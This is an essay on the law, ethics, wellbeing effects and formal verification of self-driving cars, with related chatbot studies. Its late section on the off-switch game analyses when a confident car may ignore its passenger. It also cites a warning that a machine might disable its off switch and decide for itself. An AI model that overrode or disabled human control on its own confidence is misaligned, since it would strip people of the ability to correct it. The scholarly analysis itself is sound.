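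Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on a general standard of driving and has no special rule for dilemmas. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to ensure that such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company behind the car answers to the regulator. A company would probably struggle to offer a Mad Max profile under these rules, because a careful and competent driver doesn't drive at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone and the company could no longer blame the user.

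The strictest rules therefore apply to cars in which the user decides least. German and British self-driving rules do not cover supervised systems such as Tesla's because a human is still meant to be in charge. Tesla uses the same fact as its main argument for the offset. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* summarises Tesla's position that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

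### Driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses where to go but normally has no control over how far the car may exceed the speed limit. The operator sets the driving style for the whole fleet and cannot blame a human driver for it. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

An operator also sees risks that no individual owner would notice. In the invented overtaking example, the cyclist's risk of death was five in a billion if the car squeezed past and one in a billion if it waited. An owner who squeezed past 1,000 cyclists a year for 50 years would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever killing one, and would probably conclude that her setting was harmless. An operator whose cars overtook 100 million cyclists a year would expect a death every two years if they squeezed past and one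 every ten years if they waited. It would see the difference in its accident records, insurance costs and press coverage.

That gives operators a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't make them impartial, because only passengers pay fares. An article in Behavioral Scientist describes two hypothetical car models after millions of miles. Cyclists make up 80 percent of the deaths connected with the first model and its own passengers make up 20 percent. For the second, the shares are reversed. Customers would probably prefer the first. Judging which model was worse would also require the total number of deaths, but a regulator could at least ask a few operators for these figures. Such a pattern would be much harder to find among a million owners who had each chosen their own settings.

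### Whether legal limits on choice are enough

Speeding resembles Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, since each driver saves time but puts others in more danger. A legal limit on the user's choice can address this without imposing one driving style on every car, as long as the software enforces it. The European offset doesn't quite do this, because it allows speeds ten percent above the limit, which is much better than 50 percent but still illegal.

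Tesla can reply that a car doing 30 while everyone else does 45 is a hazard, and that matching traffic is safer. This may be true on some roads, but it justifies speeding only because other cars speed, and the argument weakens as more cars run the same software. If most of those cars kept to the limit, the median speed would fall and a car obeying the limit would no longer stand out. The strongest argument for making speed compliance mandatory is that a rule for every automated car would lower the median, which a car matching traffic never will. If compliance were left to owners, each one who chose it would be driving slower than the surrounding traffic.

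Owners could still have plenty of choice under such a rule. Tesla could bring back the maximum speed setting, restrict it to speeds at or below the limit, and separate it from the choice of how often to change lanes. That would suit Magid, who wants to turn the speed down, and drivers who worry about tickets. It wouldn't suit the owner in Electrek, who prefers to go 10 km/h over the limit, because the rule would forbid that. Drivers would also need a way to correct the car when it misreads a sign, and some would abuse it. A record of each correction would at least show who had decided to go faster.

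Speed is the easy case because the public limit is posted on a sign. For most of what the car's planner trades off, the law is vaguer or sets no number. German traffic rules require at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere, so a car there could refuse closer passes whatever its owner wanted. But no posted limit covers how long the car should wait behind the cyclist before passing, or how gently it should brake when she wobbles. Where the law sets no limit, a user who may choose anything legal can put nearly all of the remaining risk on the cyclist, and the argument for a public cap on that risk is still as strong.

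## Whether giving people what they choose makes them better off

Suppose the public caps the risk to cyclists, and the passenger may choose freely below the cap. She gets the car she asked for, but philosophers disagree about whether her life goes better as a result, because they disagree about what makes any life go well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard theories. Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

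Suppose the punctual passenger sets *w* at 1 and then rides tensely, expecting another near miss. A hedonist would say she has made her mornings worse. A desire theorist would say she is better off in one respect, because she wanted to be on time and she is. An objective list theorist might include health on the list and so count the strain against the setting, even if she didn't mind it.

### The case for trusting preferences

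Desire theory most directly supports building a car around its user's choices. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". In support, the philosopher Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of it. It is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things that will never appeal to her.

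Economists also had a practical reason to rely on choices. Anyone can observe choices, whereas pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare between them. Engineers who learn from driving data are in much the same position.

One objection is that people want things that are bad for them. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists respond that his wellbeing depends on what he would want if he knew all the facts. Heathwood prefers the simpler reply that eating the pie satisfies one of his present desires but frustrates many others, such as his desires to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike, so it is bad for him overall. The same reply fits the tense passenger, who wants to be punctual but also wants to arrive calm. On this view, the car's mistake is to serve only the wish she expressed.

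What people would choose if they were better informed may not be good for them as they are. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he were better educated, but that giving it to him now would do him no favour. Similarly, a driver who had studied thousands of crash reports might want a very cautious car, but without that knowledge she might hate riding in it. Some philosophers therefore ask what a person's informed self would want for her actual self. That helps only if the informed self wishes the actual one well, and it is hard to say what wishing someone well means without already knowing what is good for her.

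### The case against

Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, and pain if the dose is missed. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, but it is hard to see what she has gained. A desire theorist can answer that her preference about her life as a whole, which is not to be an addict, matters more than her daily cravings. But people can also lack preferences about lives they have never known. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who might have been happier as a gardener, but who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working outside the monastery as a cook or gardener would be like.

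Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, so a ranking of two options leaves out why someone ranked them that way. Preferences also adapt to what is available. Suppose a blind woman stopped visiting friends across town years ago because the journey was too difficult. A driverless car that learned from her requests would infer that she rarely wants to go out.

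Better information can correct a false belief, but it doesn't fully solve this problem. When someone's values change, the old and new preferences may be equally well informed. If the machine helped cause the change, satisfying the new preferences does little to justify that change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with a shared ideal of good assistance, under which it respects the user's values and autonomy without manipulating her or harming others. They treat the preferences it learns as information about what people care about.

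They accept ordinary reward functions for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people know how to weigh time against comfort and face no sharp moral dilemma. Much of driving fits that description. Overtaking a cyclist fits it less well, because the task is narrow but the trade-off is partly moral.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a position between the two sides. His *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) argues that wellbeing does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) gives two reasons why satisfying people's preferences may not make them better off: they act on false beliefs, and they often want things for other people's sake. But choices can still be evidence of what is good for the chooser. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences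 for well-being policy?*, lists Hausman's three conditions for this: the chooser has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and is choosing for her own benefit.

Some of a car's settings meet these conditions better than others. A passenger who chooses gentler braking has felt both kinds, knows which makes her ill and is choosing for herself, so her choice is good evidence that gentler braking makes her better off. Her choice of *w* is much weaker evidence. She can't perceive a risk of five in a billion, and if she gives cyclists more room than she has to, she is probably doing it for them. Her generosity may be an excellent reason to give cyclists room, but it isn't evidence that doing so benefits her.

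### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on users' behaviour for longer than car companies have. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost or linger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared that feed with a list of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. They recruited 806 American users, collected the top ten posts from each feed, and asked them about each post in random order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary.

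| What the team measured | Ranked feed compared with newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts: all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts: political posts | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, which suggested that they preferred it. But people said they liked it only very slightly more overall, and they liked its political posts less. Time spent was therefore a misleading measure of how they felt about the political posts, the part of the feed that made them angriest.

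Asking people what they want had a drawback too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and posts attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The team had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a real feed built this way might do better.

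For cars, the nearest equivalent of a click is a person taking over the driving. As with Tesla's disengagements, a lack of takeovers shows only what people will put up with.

### Chatbots and loneliness

The feed study measured reactions to single posts, while studies of chatbots have followed people for weeks and measured how they were doing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness (from 1 to 4), time with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and compulsive or harmful use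 (1 to 5).

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, even after the team adjusted for their initial loneliness (regression coefficient 0.03). Heavier users also socialised less (−0.05) and scored higher on dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). If more use meant more benefit, we would expect all four coefficients to have the opposite sign.

However, the team didn't assign how long people used the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the season was responsible. Usage was also partly artificial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, gives the payment for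 completing the study as $100, and participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, barely more than the minimum.

The most popular version wasn't the most harmful either. People used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day and text for 4.35. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely (−0.03) and less dependent (−0.11) than those with text, though these advantages faded among heavy users. The voice also led people to talk for longer, so a comparison that holds time constant doesn't capture its whole effect.

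A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), deals with the main weakness by assigning people to stop using AI, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. Loneliness fell further in the two-week group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028). This is better evidence that people's ordinary use of AI was making them a little lonelier, but it isn't conclusive. The trial had three primary outcomes, and if they were independent, luck alone would produce at least one result this strong about 8 percent of the time. The participants also knew they had given up AI, and may have made more of an effort to see friends.

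Results also depend on when people are measured. The experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured people before and after 15-minute conversations, and the reduction in loneliness may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) spent a month comparing chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood in the moment by 2.53 percentage points, but the improvement shrank from session to session. After a month, they made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD) or social health (0.04 SD, with a margin of error that included zero). People stayed attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less, as in a milder version of Parfit's drug example.

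A chatbot built for a particular benefit can still deliver it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, found that users of a mental health tool had more positive emotion than the control group after six weeks (0.33 SD), and a larger drop in loneliness. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, also rates the evidence for therapeutic chatbots as stronger than the evidence for companion chatbots. Results for older people are too imprecise to support a conclusion. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 participants, and its estimate of the effect on loneliness ranges from a very large reduction to a large increase.

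Together, these studies give little evidence that people are usually wrong about what is good for them. They do show that a company can't conclude that a service benefits people just because they use it. If a driverless taxi firm's passengers take more trips each month, the firm has evidence that they like the service, but it would need other evidence to show that their lives are going better.

### Three kinds of autonomy in a car

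Another reason to respect people's choices is that running one's own life may be valuable in itself. An objective list can include this autonomy. But a car can support one kind of autonomy while reducing another. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) distinguishes control over driving decisions, freedom to pursue a good life by getting around, and a say in transport policy.

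Control over driving decisions favours partial automation. Someone who wants to stop early out of consideration for a pedestrian needs a car that lets her. Freedom to get around favours full automation, because people who can't drive due to blindness or frailty usually can't supervise a car either. No single level of automation gives both groups what they want. The third kind of autonomy matters because someone has to decide which cars to develop and for whom. If manufacturers design mainly for wealthy, able-bodied drivers, blind people may never get a car they can use.

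Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, thinks the debate focuses too much on crash dilemmas and should look at functions cars already have, such as automated route planning. A driver may avoid a road for reasons that no route planner has data on, including privacy. Driver assistance can support her control, for instance by warning her she is getting tired, or undermine it by leaving her unsure whether she or the car is in charge.

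Santoni de Sio and Fossa expect full automation to reduce stress, fatigue and road rage, free up travel time, and give people more choice about where to live. These predictions are plausible, but the chapter contains no measurements of them. Better access should be the easiest benefit to confirm, since researchers could count how many trips disabled people make alone before and after a service arrives, and ask what the trips were for. The benefit of freed time is harder to confirm, because a commuter who gains an hour a day may read novels, answer her employer's emails, or move farther from work and spend two hours in the car.

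### What the cabin records

A car could try to measure its passengers' wellbeing directly. A camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road might also detect signs of tiredness or distress, and other sensors could record her pulse. Havens told Conn in 2017 that most cars already harvested such data, though he gave no source. He wanted proof that his own car would not do so.

The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires systems that detect drowsy or distracted drivers to process the data inside a closed loop, delete it immediately and never make it available to third parties. Driving data has had less protection in the United States. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling drivers' location and driving data without their informed consent, including to agencies that supplied insurers. Drivers had signed up for the service that collected the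 data, but the Commission said the enrolment process misled them. Their sign-ups therefore fail Hausman's first condition and are poor evidence that the service was good for them.

Even well-meant monitoring can conflict with privacy, as with autoELF's health monitor, and being watched may itself make passengers feel worse. A short voluntary survey would collect less data.

### Why wellbeing makes a poor objective

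If choices are unreliable evidence of wellbeing, an alternative is to have the car maximise wellbeing directly, but one difficulty is that effects on wellbeing are slow to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. The team waited about a year between its two surveys, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second. Driving software may change several times in a year, so in a similar study of cars, the version studied might be replaced before the results arrived.

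Wellbeing also has many causes. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Factors such as neuroticism and social network size explained about half the variation in loneliness, and the amount of chatbot use did not directly predict it. A car's driving style probably affects a person's life less than a chatbot they confide in. If one style raised life satisfaction by 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If it raised life satisfaction by 0.01 SD, they would need about 157,000 in each group. Life satisfaction therefore could not guide a car's planner in a single decision, such as whether to overtake a cyclist.

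A faster measure, such as the passenger's pulse or her rating at the end of the ride, has a different problem. When a system optimises a measure, the measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, a car that learns to keep its passenger's pulse low could give cyclists more room, or it could darken the side windows so that she doesn't see how close they are. Both lower her pulse, but darkening the windows doesn't lengthen the trip.

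Defenders of wellbeing indicators can reply that a car doesn't have to maximise them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule a system follows from the standard people use to judge the results. The car could follow ordinary rules about clearance, speed and comfort while an outside body checks every year or so how passengers and cyclists are doing. Similarly, readers' answers about anger in the Twitter study were informative partly because Twitter wasn't ranking posts by those answers.

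This reply also helps answer Hersch's objection to Hausman. Hersch argues that many measures besides choices could count as evidence of wellbeing, and that Hausman's account doesn't settle which to trust when they conflict. A car's objective has to combine these measures into one number, but an auditor doesn't have to resolve the conflict. If passengers report less stress but local cyclists ride less often, the auditor can publish both findings and investigate the cars' close passes.

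An audit can still gradually become an objective. If a company's licence or its managers' bonuses depend on the passenger survey, its engineers will learn which changes raise the score and will again have a reason to darken the windows. The auditor can make this harder by choosing whom to survey, changing some of the questions each year and checking the answers against data the company can't easily influence, such as hospital records and counts of cyclists.

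## What can be proved about a car that has been given values

A proof can be ready before a company sells its first car, whereas an audit can cover only what cars have already done to people. But a proof supports only the implementation claim, that the car does what its objective specifies. Every proof also rests on assumptions, which differ so much between methods that two cars advertised as "provably aligned" might have almost nothing in common.

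### Turning a ranking into weights

Most people find it easier to say that safety matters more than comfort than to say how much more. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a 2023 paper led by the IIIA research institute in Barcelona, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues show how to compute weights from such a ranking, using a method they call ethical embedding.

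The designers rank the values and write a separate reward function for each. The car's own goal, such as reaching its destination, counts as a value called achievement, which must never be ranked first. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on the top value and, among the policies that tie on that value, as well as possible on the next, and so on down the ranking.

The team proves that in any finite world of this kind, some set of positive weights makes every best policy an ethical one. An ordinary learner that maximises the weighted total will then respect the ranking. Such weights exist because a finite world has only finitely many policies to compare. Suppose that every policy that falls short on safety does so by at least 2 points and gains at most 30 points of comfort in return. If comfort has a weight of 1, any safety weight above 15 makes the loss in safety outweigh the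 gain in comfort. To find suitable weights, the software finds the policies that would be best under some set of positive weights and picks the ethical one. It then uses linear programming, a standard way to optimise a sum under a list of inequalities, to find the smallest weights under which that policy scores higher than all the others.

In the team's example, a car crosses a small grid of streets where two pedestrians choose their crossings at random. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above achievement. The car loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy patch. It gains 14 achievement points for arriving and loses one for each move before that. The software found 14 candidate policies, and the table shows two of them.

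| | Achievement | Comfort | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | |
| Policy that cares only about arriving | 10 | −20 | −7.5 | −9.1 |
| Ethical policy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A simple learning algorithm trained with these weights learned the ethical policy, as the theorem predicts. The car scored four fewer achievement points, equivalent to about four extra moves, and no longer hit anyone or anything.

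Although safety ranks first, it has a lower weight than comfort, so this car loses 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for hitting a bump. That does no harm on a map where the car can avoid both, but on a street where it had to hit one, a car with the same weights would hit the pedestrian. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees the ranking only in the world for which the designers computed the weights.

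The proofs require a complete description of each new world, with every state it can be in and the exact probability of everything the pedestrians might do. The car must also detect everything that matters, so the proofs don't cover Thornton's crossing, where a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian. Computing time also grows quickly. In artificial test worlds, the computation took about six seconds with four values and 2,401 states, and nearly five hours with seven values and about 820,000 states, which is still far fewer states than a real street has.

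A strict ranking also rules out trade-offs. In the overtaking example, a car that puts safety first stays behind the cyclist because that is least risky. But if staying parked were even safer, the same ranking would keep the car parked, however late its passenger was. The grid example avoids this problem because the car can reduce its safety losses to exactly zero.

### Rules that others can add to but not overturn

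Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranked rules that the driverless car company nuTonomy used. Each rule scores possible outcomes by how badly they break it, so a car that has to exceed the speed limit will still try to do so as briefly as possible. The team suggests scoring unavoidable collisions by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

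A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule with higher priority. Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules, and where they leave a pair unranked, the manufacturer is free to choose.

In their main theorem, Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change to a rulebook cannot reverse a preference it already contained: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. A regulator could therefore rank cyclists' clearance above progress, then let manufacturers and users add their own rules underneath. Nothing they added could make the car prefer a close pass because it saved time. The theorem makes precise the idea of setting public limits while leaving users some choice.

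The theorem covers which outcomes count as better, not whether the car predicts them correctly or finds the best one. It also can't show that the priorities are right. In one experiment, the team gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were creeping towards the car. At 9.5 metres per second, with braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it had to hit one of them. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake. When collisions that were its fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, even though the impact was harder.

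Both cars followed their rulebooks perfectly. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulators should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. That would be a large job, because they estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. Their cars used about 15.

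### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology, proposed a more widely used set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim to prove that the car never causes a crash. They don't try to prove that it will never be in one, because no car can guarantee that. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

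They formalise five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. For a car following another in the same direction, the rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum gap:

safe gap = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

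Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes *r* seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to *a*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The car in front brakes by at most *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front needs. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

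Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 29 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 | 34 m |
| The response takes one second | 44 m |
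| The car in front can stop dead | 54 m |
| The car behind manages only 2, because of ice | 96 m |

As long as the gap is large enough, the car behind may drive in any way. Once the gap becomes too small, the car must respond in time and brake at the required rate until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front. They start at a safe moment and show that the car reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and so on indefinitely. They extend the proof to several lanes, where no cars collide if all of them respond properly.

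The guarantee depends on the numbers the designers assume. If they assume the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops five metres sooner than expected, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at about 25 km/h. Assuming that every car can stop instantly would prevent this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the numbers, which means deciding how much safety to give up to keep traffic moving.

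*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the car also needs correct measurements for the formula, and that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on a dry, flat road. If engineers used the worst case everywhere, few people would want the car. The paper proposes dividing conditions into small regions with strict bounds and proving safety in each, but the car has to detect which region it is in.

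*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the model as a case study in formal verification and testing, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any delay in the connection would lengthen the response time. As the table shows, an extra half second adds 15 metres to the gap.

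Safety in this sense still falls well short of what a cyclist values. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the car and the cyclist could each accelerate towards the other at 0.5 metres per second squared for one second, then decelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Each would move 37.5 centimetres, so with a margin of 10 centimetres the minimum safe gap is 85 centimetres. A car could pass at 90 centimetres without violating the formula, even though it would frighten the cyclist and break the German rule of 1.5 metres.

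### Proving that a program picks the least bad plan

A different kind of proof deals with the program that chooses between plans. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a belief-desire-intention agent, the same type of program that Umbrello and Yampolskiy would put in charge of a car, and verified that it chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The team's earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, shows in detail how this works for an unmanned aircraft.

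The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air. When none of its plans works, it requests new ones from a planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on a runway. If it turns left, it may damage itself and the runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff. If it goes straight on, it may hit another aircraft with people on board. The program compares the most serious concern each plan would violate and chooses the left turn.

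In a second scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The team analysed this scenario with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The checker confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every plan not yet tried violated a concern at least as serious. Each check took less than half a minute and covered 54 states.

The proof is complete but covers only a tiny model. The team wrote the planner's outputs by hand for each scenario and assumed that designers know every context in advance. If a planner failed to detect the member of staff on the right, the aircraft could turn towards her without violating any of the proved properties.

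The ranking also leaves out how likely or how bad a violation would be. Squeezing past a cyclist and passing wide both put her at some risk, so the program would count them as equally bad for her safety, even though the close pass is five times as dangerous. It might then choose the close pass for some trivial reason, such as a lower risk of scratching the paint. Designers could avoid this by defining the concern as passing within 1.5 metres, but then they make the ethical judgement when they choose that distance.

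### Whether a car gains by letting its user stop it

These proofs assume that the objective or the ranking is already settled. Russell's proposal instead leaves the car uncertain about what its user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) proves that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

In an invented example, a car comes up behind a tractor and isn't sure whether its passenger would like to overtake. Overtaking is worth 10 points to her if she would and −15 if she wouldn't. Staying behind is worth 0 either way. The car can overtake at once, stay behind, or announce that it is about to overtake and let her cancel.

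If she cancels exactly when overtaking would be bad for her, announcing is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the car is unsure whether she wants to overtake. A car that is 70 percent sure she does expects 2.5 points from going at once (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15) and 7 from announcing (0.7 × 10), because she would cancel in the bad cases. Since the car's only goal is to benefit her, it has no reason to disable the cancel button.

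But people sometimes press the wrong button, so the next table gives the expected points if she makes the wrong choice a fixed share of the time.

| How sure the car is that she wants to overtake | Overtake at once | Announce: she never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 8.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

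A car that is 70 percent sure should let its passenger decide unless she errs about 40 percent of the time. One that is 95 percent sure should ignore a passenger who errs one time in ten, and one that is certain should ignore anybody who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people mostly slip up when little is at stake, but they find the same pattern. If the car's belief follows a bell curve, the gain from letting her decide is the variance of that belief times how closely her decisions track what is good for her, minus the size of the car's average estimate times the chance that she overrules the car.

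They accept that ignoring the user is sometimes right. A car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch, and the same would apply to autoELF, the family car meant to carry children by themselves. But too much confidence makes a car hard to correct, and too little makes it less useful. The theorem therefore protects the user only if the car's confidence is justified.

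The model covers a single decision and makes the user's button the car's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the user knows what the action is worth to her and the robot doesn't, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out. That is plausible when the car is sitting behind a tractor, but the user can't perceive the risk of passing close to a cyclist, who has no button.

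This theorem comes closest to the one Russell wanted. It shows that if the passenger doesn't err much, she does at least as well when the car waits for her decision. Here, doing well means only satisfying her own preferences.

### Proofs about neural networks

Much current driving software is a large neural network with no ranked rules to inspect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of such systems, finds that most evidence for their safety comes from benchmarks and that formal verification is far less developed.

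In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) show what can be proved about small networks. They trained four to steer a simulated car from camera images, the largest with about 102,000 artificial neurons. For each position on the road, they blended an image taken in clear weather with one taken in fog, at night or in low sun. They then used software to calculate, from the trained weights, how far the steering could drift for any mix of the two images. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side before it left its lane.

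The calculation covers every setting at once, an advantage over test driving, which samples only some conditions. On one road it included 133 positions and took minutes on a single graphics processor. Testing even ten settings at each position would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation also showed that one network steered worst at an intermediate setting, which tests at only the lowest and highest settings would miss.

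The proof is narrow, though. The networks only steer, at a constant 20 miles per hour, and a blend of two images may not look like real light fog. The team left out rain because the simulator renders it partly at random. To work out whether a steering error would take the car out of its lane, they needed an estimate of how long the error would last, which they fitted to simulated drives rather than proved.

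Large planners are harder to verify. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) note in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that verification tools scale to a few hundred neurons, while such planners often contain millions. Ghalan and colleagues got well past that size because they asked about one unknown, the dial, instead of thousands of independent pixels. Nath and colleagues leave the big network unverified. Instead, they train a small network to follow paths that the big one proposes, and verify the small network together with the robot's motion. The robot then uses a library of verified paths similar to those the big network would have produced. This improved safety in simulations and on a real wheeled robot, but it was not tested on a car in traffic.

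A car could also keep its large planner and add a checker. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes designs in which the network proposes actions and a separate module blocks any that break a safety constraint. The module might enforce the RSS gap or a minimum clearance, and a proof about the module would hold however the network arrived at its proposal. But the module can enforce only rules that somebody has stated exactly. The review names vague rules in ordinary language as a major obstacle, and "don't intimidate cyclists" is a rule of that kind.

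### Whether general limits on proof apply to cars

Some researchers argue that nobody can prove an AI aligned. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. The program must never open a certain safe, and the gatekeeper accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Watching the program run will eventually expose any violation, but Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checks, however long, can clear every program that complies.

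One of his example programs searches for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. More generally, a gatekeeper who could clear every safe program could also work out whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a related result, Rice's theorem, to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of a general AI that may meet any situation.

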